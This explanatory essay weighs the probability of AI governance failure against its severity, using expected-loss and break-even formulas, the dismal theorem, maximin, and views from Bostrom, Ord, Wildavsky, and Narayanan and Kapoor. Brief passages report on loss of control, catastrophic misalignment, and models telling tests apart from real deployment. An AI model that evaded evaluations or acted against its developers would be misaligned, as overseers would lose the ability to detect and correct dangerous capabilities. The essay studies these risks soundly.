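# Weighing how likely AI governance is to fail against how much a failure would cost

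## What is being weighed and why AI capability matters

AI governance is the body of laws, public institutions and company rules meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It can fail, as the governance of earlier technologies often has, when a legislature never passes a needed law, a regulator lacks the staff to enforce existing ones, or a company drops its own rule when a competitor pulls ahead. People who work on AI policy disagree about how likely such failures are, and at least as much about how much harm a failure would do once AI systems can do far more than they can today. Deciding how much precaution to take now requires both judgements, because a rare failure that does enormous harm may deserve more effort to prevent than a common one that does little.

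### The comparison with social media

In American politics, the argument often starts from social media. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by telling his colleagues that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and "failed to seize that moment", and that it now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". Senator Richard Durbin, who follows him in the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), was less hopeful. He said that Congress is not designed for rapid technological change and that the Senate exists to slow things down. A week earlier, his committee had approved four bills on the abuse of children online, a problem that he said had waited almost two decades for attention.

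The complaint about Congress was still current three years later. In Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*, a transcript from May 2026, senators discuss court verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico against social media companies. Several ask for a floor vote on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to protect minors.

Congress acted slowly on social media, but advocates need a further claim about the stakes to show that acting slowly on AI would do more harm. They have offered several. Schneier and Sanders (2024) argue in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* that AI will have broader effects. Social media does its damage through the way people communicate, whereas AI will also affect how they learn, design products, write laws and diagnose diseases. Blumenthal said at a later hearing that AI, once loose, would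 be "even more difficult to contain than social media", according to a release from his office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Carlton and Neikrie (2023), who both worked for groups campaigning for social media reform, argue in *To Move Forward with AI* that there is a narrow window before AI products become so entangled with the economy and politics that nobody can hold them to account.

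Breadth concerns the size of the harm, containment concerns whether anyone can undo it, and the closing window concerns the chance that governance fails. None of the three claims is quantified, and weighing the likelihood of failure against its severity is itself open to objection.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) contains a more careful version of the argument. It was written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Drawing on the histories of the internet, tobacco and energy, Bommasani and colleagues argue that if the people whose analysis "points to the most extreme risks" are right, the costs of inaction are extremely high. They say they do not know whether those people will prove right. Almost anyone can accept this conditional claim,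 including someone who thinks the extreme analyses are probably wrong. The disagreement is then about how probable those analyses have to be before they should change policy.

### Failure, capability and severity

Governance fails when the laws, institutions or company rules that should prevent a harm are absent, too weak, too late or unenforced. The failure is separate from the harm, which may never happen. A country can go years without a rule on a product and suffer no harm, because the product cannot do much damage or nobody misuses it.

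Capability is what an AI system can do, not what its owner permits or what customers use it for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines it as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them under specific conditions. Capability alone does not determine how dangerous a system is, because the setting matters too. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the safety of a knife with the safety of a knife on a playground.

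Severity is the size of the harm when a failure occurs, in deaths, money or lasting damage to institutions. These are hard to put on one scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using a five-level scale. "Severe" covered up to a million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. In the published summary of the scale, a loss of $50 billion falls between these two levels. And if a million deaths equals $100 billion, a life is worth $100,000, a figure few safety regulators would defend. The researchers warn that the harms listed at each level might not be equivalent, and say they used the best rubric they could find.

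Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers look at marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what society already tolerates from older technologies such as search engines. Fraud that criminals would have committed without AI should therefore not be counted.

### Expected loss

Three quantities get mixed up in this debate: the chance that governance fails, the chance that serious harm follows if it does, and the size of that harm. Durbin's remark about the Senate bears on the chance of failure and tells a listener nothing about the damage. The survey by Saeri and colleagues invites the opposite slip. On average their experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons. But that figure belongs to a scenario in which companies and governments carry on as before and add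 no new protections against AI risks. It is closer to the chance of harm given weak governance than to a forecast that governance will be weak. (The researchers also caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.)

Multiplying the chance of failure by the chance that serious harm follows gives the probability that both happen. If governance has a 50% chance of failing, and a failure leads to serious harm one time in ten, the joint probability is 5%. Multiplying again by the size of the harm gives the expected loss:

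L(C) = P(C) × S(C)

Here C is capability, P is the probability that governance fails and serious harm follows, and S is the average size of the harm in those cases. P and S are both written with C because both may change as systems become more capable. L leaves out harm that occurs even when the rules work as intended, and that harm may be considerable. In the same survey, five of the 24 risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10% in a scenario with practical protections in place.

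The following figures are invented, to show how the formula behaves over a single year.

| Case | P | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Severity rises tenfold, probability halves | 2.5% | $100 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Severity rises tenfold, loss stays level | 0.5% | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

In the middle row, better governance has halved the chance of a harmful failure, but the expected loss is still five times higher. To keep the expected loss level, P would have to fall to 0.5%, a tenfold cut to match the tenfold rise in severity. Expected loss grows whenever severity rises by a larger factor than probability falls. The central worry about capable AI is therefore that expected loss could rise even as institutions get better at preventing failures. If severity only doubled while the probability halved, the expected loss would stay the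 same. Nobody has measured how either quantity changes with capability.

The chance of at least one failure grows with time. If the chance is 5% a year, it reaches 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten years. At 2.5% a year the ten-year figure is about 22%, and at 0.5% about 5%. These figures assume that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year doesn't affect the next, which is doubtful if people tighten the rules after a first accident. Whether the 40% or the average loss matters more depends on the harm. Where a society can pay for the damage and rebuild, the average loss is a reasonable guide, and ten years at $0.5 billion a year comes to $5 billion. For an irreversible harm, one that nobody can undo by any acceptable means after noticing it, the chance of even one failure matters more, because a single occurrence may rule out the future that the average was supposed to cover.

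### Why companies set limits on capability

AI companies have mostly written their safety rules around C and left P and S vague. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm a company will accept, from capability thresholds, which mark what a model can do before it becomes too risky to release. At the time, companies had adopted capability thresholds but did not seem to use risk thresholds for their big decisions. One reason, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a risk model covering every possible scenario is extremely difficult to build. A developer can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is much harder to estimate how many people will then attempt one and how successful they will be.

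The gap remained at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' plans for managing severe risks, scores one developer zero on whether it states its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. The company had described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but attached no probability to any specific risk. Readers of such a document can learn which capability triggers extra safeguards, but cannot work out what expected loss the company considers acceptable.

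Capability is still worth monitoring, because a system that cannot help anyone build a weapon will not cause a weapons disaster, however weak the law is. But an estimate of expected loss based on capability is only as accurate as the assumed link between what a model can do and what happens in the world.

### Deep uncertainty and the evidence dilemma

Insurers can use past records to estimate how many houses will burn down, but AI policy has no comparable record. It faces deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the model for estimating them. Bommasani and colleagues report that for dangers such as AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control over AI systems, some experts think the risk is decades away while others think society-wide harm could arise within months. Bengio and colleagues describe plausible paths to 2030 ranging from a plateau near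 current capabilities to dramatic acceleration, and their contributors disagree about how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards are adequate.

When estimates of P differ, the expected loss differs by the same factor. Suppose everyone accepts a severity of $100 billion, but credible estimates of P run from 0.1% to 10%. The expected loss is then between $0.1 billion and $10 billion. A precaution that costs $1 billion and removes the risk entirely would be well worth buying at the highest estimate but not at the lowest.

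Waiting for better numbers is also risky, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". The first edition of their report, from January 2025, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, warned that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", and that waiting could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly. The 2026 edition puts more weight on the harm that acting early could do. Its main text warns that early interventions may be "ineffective or even harmful" and that policymakers may entrench them, though the glossary keeps the older word "unnecessary". The change matters here because a harmful rule can add to the losses, whereas an unnecessary one wastes some money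 and effort.

Governments also cannot count on getting the evidence by waiting. Developers keep much of what they know about their systems private. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The most convincing evidence about P and S would be a series of serious failures, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

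Bommasani and colleagues think policymakers can count theory, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They also favour measures that produce evidence as they operate, such as publication requirements, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These proposals ease the dilemma but don't remove it. A reporting system can count small incidents, but it may reveal little about a kind of failure that has never happened.

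### The four questions in dispute

The disagreement about how much precaution to take comes down to four questions. Does the harm from a governance failure grow as AI becomes more capable, and how steeply? Does the chance of a harmful failure rise or fall over the same period? How far can we rely on the available estimates of severity and probability? And what does society lose by acting early against a danger that turns out to be small? L(C) leaves out this last loss because it counts only the losses from failure, so a policymaker who tried to minimise L alone would ban the technology.

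## The case that failures become too costly to repeat

Some of the people most worried about AI think a governance failure could do so much harm that society must not let even one happen. People have often made or changed safety rules after a disaster, once they worked out what caused it. On this view, learning from disasters stops working once a technology is powerful enough, so policymakers have to prevent the first disaster without having seen one.

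### Losing trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorts dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. The most severe are existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He argues that disasters such as Chernobyl, the world wars and AIDS shaped how humanity manages risk, and that they left survivors who could adjust. An existential disaster would give nobody that chance, so Bostrom calls the usual approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "unworkable". Societies would have to anticipate the danger and pay for prevention before any disaster had proved the need.

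One of Bostrom's examples is the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people at the time worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people running it had to rely on what they knew then and could not safely settle the question with a trial run.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a similar view in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Chivers's review in the *Spectator* reports the point that nobody can learn by trial and error to avoid a disaster that can happen only once. Ord traces the danger to a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. He writes that humanity lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover (quoted in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*).

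Ord also thinks that trial and error works badly for disasters well short of extinction. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he says that it depends on people still feeling "the sting of the last error", which may last a couple of election cycles or sometimes generations. He was talking about once-in-a-century events such as COVID-19, where billions of people survive and learn a lesson but later forget it.

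These are separate claims. The one about extinction is much harder to dispute, but it covers few of the harms that AI policy deals with. After a cyberattack that cost $100 billion, investigators, courts and angry voters would still be there to respond. Anyone who says that society cannot afford to learn from such an attack has to show that the attack would cost more than prevention.

### How capability could raise severity

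People who hold this position describe three ways more capable AI could make a failure worse. The first is by widening its reach. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that as human powers expand, so does the scale of their consequences, good and bad. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people already use leading AI systems every week, so a flaw in one popular system could affect many of them before anyone noticed a pattern.

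A failure can also reach further when a technology puts destructive power into more hands. Bostrom points out that most people have been unable to build nuclear weapons because weapons-grade fissile material is rare and expensive. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is something easily made that can cause vast harm, that nobody can defend against, and that someone in a large enough population will use. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, raise a similar worry about AI. They fear that developers will openly release models capable of helping malicious people build biological weapons.

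Second, failures could do more damage by happening faster. Regulators often limit a disaster partway through, by recalling a drug or grounding an aircraft, but that only works if the damage builds more slowly than the response. Barnett and Scher expect AI systems to surpass humans in every strategically relevant activity, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s. Such a system could finish doing harm before officials had established what happened.

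The third route is irreversibility. A failure that costs $10 billion a year costs $30 billion in total if people fix it after three years, but the total keeps growing if nobody can ever fix it. Extinction is the extreme case, but Ord gave others in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books: a ruined environment in which the survivors can never rebuild civilisation, or a "world in chains". Barnett and Scher include a stable, global authoritarian regime among the outcomes they fear from AI.

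### Big bang, low bar

If failures can become extremely severe, policymakers need to know how likely a disaster must be before it deserves their time. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Price objects that the editors dismissed the doomsday warnings without anything like the certainty that a danger of that size calls for, though he does not claim that the warnings are right.

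Price supports the rule with a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept a very high rate of false alarms because missing a heart attack is so harmful. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. The burden of proof falls on whichever side's mistake would do more damage. In the AI debate, Price puts it on those who want to set the worry aside.

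His main case history is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven after cold weather caused seals in the booster rockets to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had predicted a catastrophe six months earlier, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. NASA officials objected to their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100.

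Price wants a far stricter standard for a technology that might threaten everyone, and suggests commercial aviation as a starting point. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly 1 accident in 10 million flights. He calls this "a very crude upper bound" on acceptable risk, but it is cruder than it looks because he does not say what would count as a flight for AI. The standard would be extremely strict if a flight meant the release of a new leading model, but if it meant one person using AI for a week, it would allow 70 disasters a week among 700 million users.

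Bostrom gives another reason to distrust very low estimates in general. An expert may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but the analysis behind that figure may be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. The reasoning is sound, but I made up both inputs for illustration, and people in a real dispute would have to guess at them too.

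### The break-even probability

Examining a danger is cheap, so a low bar for attention is easy to accept. Paying for a precaution needs a calculation. The expected loss is again p × S, the probability of a harmful failure times its severity. Let c be the cost of a precaution, and e the share of the harm that it prevents. With the precaution, society pays c for certain and still faces an expected loss of (1 − e) × p × S. The precaution pays for itself when

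c + (1 − e) × p × S < p × S

which simplifies to c < e × p × S. The break-even probability is therefore

p = c / (e × S)

A $1 billion precaution that would prevent half of a $100 billion harm is worth its cost if the chance of the harm is above 2%. For a $1 trillion harm, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The table shows the break-even probability for the same $1 billion outlay, including cases where the precaution prevents little of the harm.

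| Severity of the harm | Precaution prevents 50% | Precaution prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | Never pays |
| $100 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 0.2% | 2% |

Raising the severity tenfold lowers the bar tenfold, which is Price's principle in numerical form. But making a precaution a tenth as effective raises the bar by the same factor. Advocates tend to argue about S, but a rule against a trillion-dollar danger can still cost more than it is worth if it barely reduces the danger. The cost c also has to include both what regulators and companies spend and everything society gives up, such as medical uses of AI that are delayed by years.

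When a failure could cause human extinction, a precaution can be worth its cost even if the probability is very low. If each life is valued at $10 million, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion. A $1 billion precaution that halves the risk is then worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 40 million. For a $1 trillion precaution, the threshold is 1 in 40,000, and almost nobody can claim to know that the risk from a new technology is lower than that.

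### When the tail has no end

The break-even formula treats S as a single known number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody can say how bad the worst case is. He used the climate as his example but built the model for rare catastrophes in general. Economists call his result the dismal theorem.

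A simplified example shows the idea of a fat tail. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 10% chance, and each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely. These losses add $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on to the expected loss, for a total of about $111 million. Now suppose each tenfold larger loss is only ten times less likely. A $10 billion loss then has a 1% chance and a $100 billion loss a 0.1% chance, and each adds another $100 million. If the possible losses have no upper limit, the expected loss is infinite.

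Weitzman reaches a similar result by looking at how much people value extra consumption, meaning the goods and services they live on. An extra unit is worth more to people the poorer they are. If consumption today is 1 and future consumption is C, an extra unit in the future is worth C^(−η) in his model, where η measures people's aversion to risk. This value grows without limit as C approaches zero. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is now when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth.

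The next step concerns the odds of ending up that poor. Let Y = ln C, which measures how much consumption grows or shrinks. If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and a known spread s, terrible outcomes become rare faster than the value of an extra unit climbs. Leaving aside the discount for time, the average value of an extra unit is then finite:

E[C^(−η)] = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

In reality nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, which leaves a wide range of values possible. Weitzman averages the bell curves over all the spreads that s might have. Because some spreads are very wide, the combined curve has much fatter tails than any ordinary bell curve. Far out in the bad tail, at a distance y from the middle, the curve's height shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/y^(n+k), where k is the strength of prior knowledge. The value of an extra unit of future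 consumption grows in proportion to e^(ηy). An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average value of that extra unit is infinite.

More data raises n and makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data changes the result. Rare catastrophes are by definition seldom observed, so experience cannot rule out the spreads that produce this result.

Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up any amount of consumption to secure one more unit for the future. Weitzman avoids this unlimited answer by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as safety regulators put a value on a human life. The policy advice then depends heavily on that value, which he describes only as "presumably very big". He also argues, contrary to scientific habit, that the more speculative the probability of an extreme disaster, the more important it is not to ignore it,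 other things being equal. For AI, this would make deep uncertainty a reason for more precaution.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted part of Weitzman's argument. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) says that Weitzman makes an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) ties the result to particular conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion.

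The model shows why those conditions matter. If scientists can put any firm upper limit on s, the bell curves in the average are too narrow to produce an infinite result. A floor under consumption also keeps the result finite. If the worst possible disaster leaves people with 1% of today's consumption, and η is 2, an extra unit of consumption can never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. With either limit, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works again.

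However, someone has to choose the floor. Moving it from 1% to 0.1% raises the ceiling from 10,000 to a million, and no data exist on life at either level. Nordhaus is right that the infinite result is fragile, and analysts who treat it as decisive are overreaching. Weitzman's more modest point still holds, because a finite answer can depend almost entirely on an assumption about the worst case. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its technicalities.

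### Maximin in catastrophic cases

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't require probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects it as a general guide to regulation because it would have governments spend heavily on worst cases that almost never happen. He finds it more attractive when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. Even then, he thinks regulators should hesitate if removing the danger would impose very high costs or sacrifice very large gains.

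Invented figures can illustrate the qualification about cost. Suppose that releasing a technology freely gains $500 billion if things go well and loses $10 trillion if they go badly, while restricting it gains $400 billion or loses $100 billion. Maximin favours restriction, and society gives up $100 billion in gains to avoid ruin, which many people would call prudent. Now suppose that restriction gains only $10 billion if things go well. Maximin still favours it. If the chance of the bad outcome later turned out to be one in a million, society would have given up $490 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $10 million. A regulator who followed Sunstein's qualification would hesitate to restrict the technology in this second case.

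Bostrom, who is deeply concerned about catastrophe, rejects maximin for a different reason. No policy reduces the chance of extinction to zero, since some remote physical event could in principle destroy the Earth tomorrow. The worst outcome is therefore the same whatever people do, and following maximin would mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near. He instead proposes maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

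Bostrom's objection defeats maximin as a universal rule. It is weaker against Sunstein's restricted version, in which a regulator compares specific options and at least one removes a specific danger. But Bostrom's replacement requires the regulator to judge which policy makes catastrophe less likely, and a regulator who turned to maximin because they had no probabilities may not be able to do that.

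### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

If a large enough S can justify a precaution at any probability, the argument may justify too much. Bostrom, for example, assumes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which gives at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives. His estimates that include minds running on computers are vastly larger.

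A critic writing for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, compares this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation is supposed to make belief in God rational however unlikely God's existence seems. With numbers this large, the reasoning can justify almost any proposal. Someone could defend a worldwide ban on advanced computer chips by claiming that it cuts extinction risk by one part in 100 million, and an opponent could claim that the ban raises the risk by two parts in 100 million because it slows medical research. Nobody has evidence to show which claim is right, so the calculation gives no guidance, even though it appears to settle the matter. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for this kind of reasoning.

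The best reply to the comparison with Pascal is that people who hold this position don't think the probabilities are tiny. Chivers reports that Ord puts the chance that humanity will not survive at about one in six. In 2013, Bostrom described estimates of 10% to 20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question, though he admitted that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. Barnett and Scher think catastrophe is highly likely on the current path. At those levels, the case for precaution doesn't depend on astronomical numbers, so the comparison does not apply. The position then depends on the estimates, and people who study extinction for a living may be more worried about it than equally informed people who chose other work.

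### Precautions that carry their own catastrophes

The break-even formula also assumes that a precaution's only downside is the money it costs. Bostrom acknowledges that this may be false. If nobody can learn from failure, institutions have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", and he thinks few can. Leaders could use speculative dangers to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. He warns that clumsy imitations of foresight could easily raise existential risk overall.

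By his definition, some precautions could themselves be existential catastrophes. He counts permanent stagnation as one, for example under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. A worldwide ban on advanced AI that nobody could ever lift might come close to that. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt to dangerous AI development until researchers can justify confidence in its safety, which could take decades. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under their plan, but the risk of a bad lock-in, in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, as medium, the same as under today's light regulation.

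The formula can take this into account. Let q be the chance that the precaution itself causes a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Ignoring the small chance that both happen, the break-even probability becomes

p = c / (e × S) + q / e

As S grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the bar never falls below the second term, q / e, because a larger S also makes the precaution's own disaster worse. Suppose a halt would halve the risk of catastrophe. Someone who puts that risk at 20% should accept the halt only if its own chance of causing an equal catastrophe is below 10%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should reject the halt if that chance is above 0.5%, even if the halt costs nothing.

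## The case for learning from failures and recovering from them

Other people draw nearly the opposite lesson from past technologies. They expect AI to cause failures but doubt that anyone can predict which ones will matter. They think a society does better to notice failures quickly, limit the damage and learn from them than to spend heavily on preventing dangers that may never arise.

### Anticipation and resilience

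In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for handling danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear and learning to recover. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, illustrates both with medicines. A regulator who forbids a drug until it is proven safe is practicing anticipation. A drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for unforeseen diseases makes a society more resilient.

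Wildavsky thought that modern societies spend too much on anticipation. In the encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, he and Adam Wildavsky write that people who want to prevent a harm must know what it will be, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. They call these requirements "large, often impossibly so". Resilience depends instead on resources that help in almost any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and competent organisations.

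An invented example shows when each strategy costs less. Suppose exactly one of twenty identified dangers will happen, and it will do $100 billion of damage. Preventing any one danger costs $10 billion and always works. Alternatively, society can spend $20 billion on a general capacity to recover, which halves the damage from whichever danger happens. The table gives the total cost, which is the spending plus the remaining damage.

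| Situation | Prevention | Capacity to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which danger is coming | $200 billion | $70 billion |
| Experts know which danger is coming | $10 billion | $70 billion |
| Nobody knows which, the damage is $1 trillion, and recovery is impossible | $200 billion | $1,020 billion |

Wildavsky believed that most decisions about new technology fit the first row, but people who fear an AI catastrophe think that AI belongs in the third row.

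Spending on prevention can also lead to deaths by leaving people poorer, since richer people tend to be healthier. The Wildavskys quote an estimate by Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. This is an argument against regulation only if the extra income itself makes people safer. Part of the link may instead exist because healthy people find it easier to earn more.

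### The condition that errors stay small

Short (1990) reports in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that Wildavsky preferred anticipation to resilience when people can both predict a change well and know what to do about it. If they have only one of the two, he leaned towards resilience, because a badly aimed precaution may do more harm than good.

He also wanted the experiments to be limited. People must sample the unknown "in small doses", he wrote, to maintain their ability to deal with surprises. A decade earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had described a hypothetical opposite case, in which the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Bostrom could agree with that, but he and Wildavsky's followers disagree about whether AI is such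 a case.

Resilience also depends on failures being independent. Wildavsky praised backups and competitive markets for dividing up risk, but Short stresses Wildavsky's caveat that a part and its backup must fail independently. Two systems that each fail one year in a hundred will both fail in the same year about once in 10,000 years if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred years if they share the flaw that causes the failures. Two rival companies that build on the same AI model may therefore provide much less of a backup than they seem to.

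Short had other doubts. Wildavsky argued that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short replied that scientists often discover hazards that were already there, and that much of the improvement in health came from monitoring, which might not have happened without more active government than Wildavsky wanted. Wildavsky also counted total benefits and harms and paid little attention to who got which, though a company's experiment may harm one town while everyone else benefits from the lessons.

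### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a similar case for AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, profoundly but slowly, over decades. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "normal" is the wrong word if they also expect AI to eventually take over much of people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

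Their central claim is that a new capability affects society only after a long chain of events. Researchers develop a better model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, so someone has a chance to intervene at every step.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change things in the world. A model that can plan a bank transfer has a capability. It gains power when a bank connects it to customers' accounts, and the bank can withhold that connection, cap transfer amounts or require a person's approval. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. In the expected-loss formula, C can rise quickly while P and S rise slowly or not at all.

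For accidents, they recommend methods that engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before release, and operators can monitor it in use, give it access only to what it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. For misuse, they want defences close to where an attack would land. Someone who asks a model for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a criminal, and the model usually has no information that distinguishes the two. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whoever wrote the message. Similarly, they would fight biological attacks by screening people who order dangerous materials.

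They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and does enormous harm, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help settle the question. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. If misalignment resembles the asteroid, governments have good reason to fund research that provides better evidence before they accept drastic restrictions. But AI researchers lack the known object and well-tested physics that astronomers had.

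### Policies that help either way

Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust the probability estimates that a cost-benefit analysis would need, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view is wrong. Their central recommendation is resilience, by which they mean that governments should try to reduce both the chance that a shock causes harm and the size of any harm that follows. This amounts to lowering P and S without predicting the particular shock.

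People worried about catastrophe could also support most of Narayanan and Kapoor's measures. These include early warning systems, technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and more funding for research on how attackers actually use AI. Some of the measures also reduce uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't find newsworthy.

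People can only learn from failures they hear about, so reporting rules also need some thought. In CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Michael Frank describes a US government programme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined it, but few shared anything useful. Reporting worked better in aviation, where companies sent their reports to a trusted research organisation, which passed them on anonymously.

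Narayanan and Kapoor also favour some policies that would be risky if their views are wrong, such as releasing models openly. Open release spreads power and gives defenders better tools, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That offers little reassurance to someone who fears a sudden catastrophe, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

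Their argument leaves a good deal of room for regulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on the harms of today's AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Their argument also excludes military AI, and they admit that a sufficiently powerful company could cause a disaster before its bad safety record put it out of business.

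### The dispute over attackers

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say Thompson accepts that AI is changing the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers are emergent and unknown even to developers, which would justify the government keeping some products off the market.

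In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan separate two arguments that readers had often confused. Slow adoption explains why AI won't replace most office workers next year, but it offers little protection against criminals, who don't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a compliance department. The case against restriction therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well everyone else prepares.

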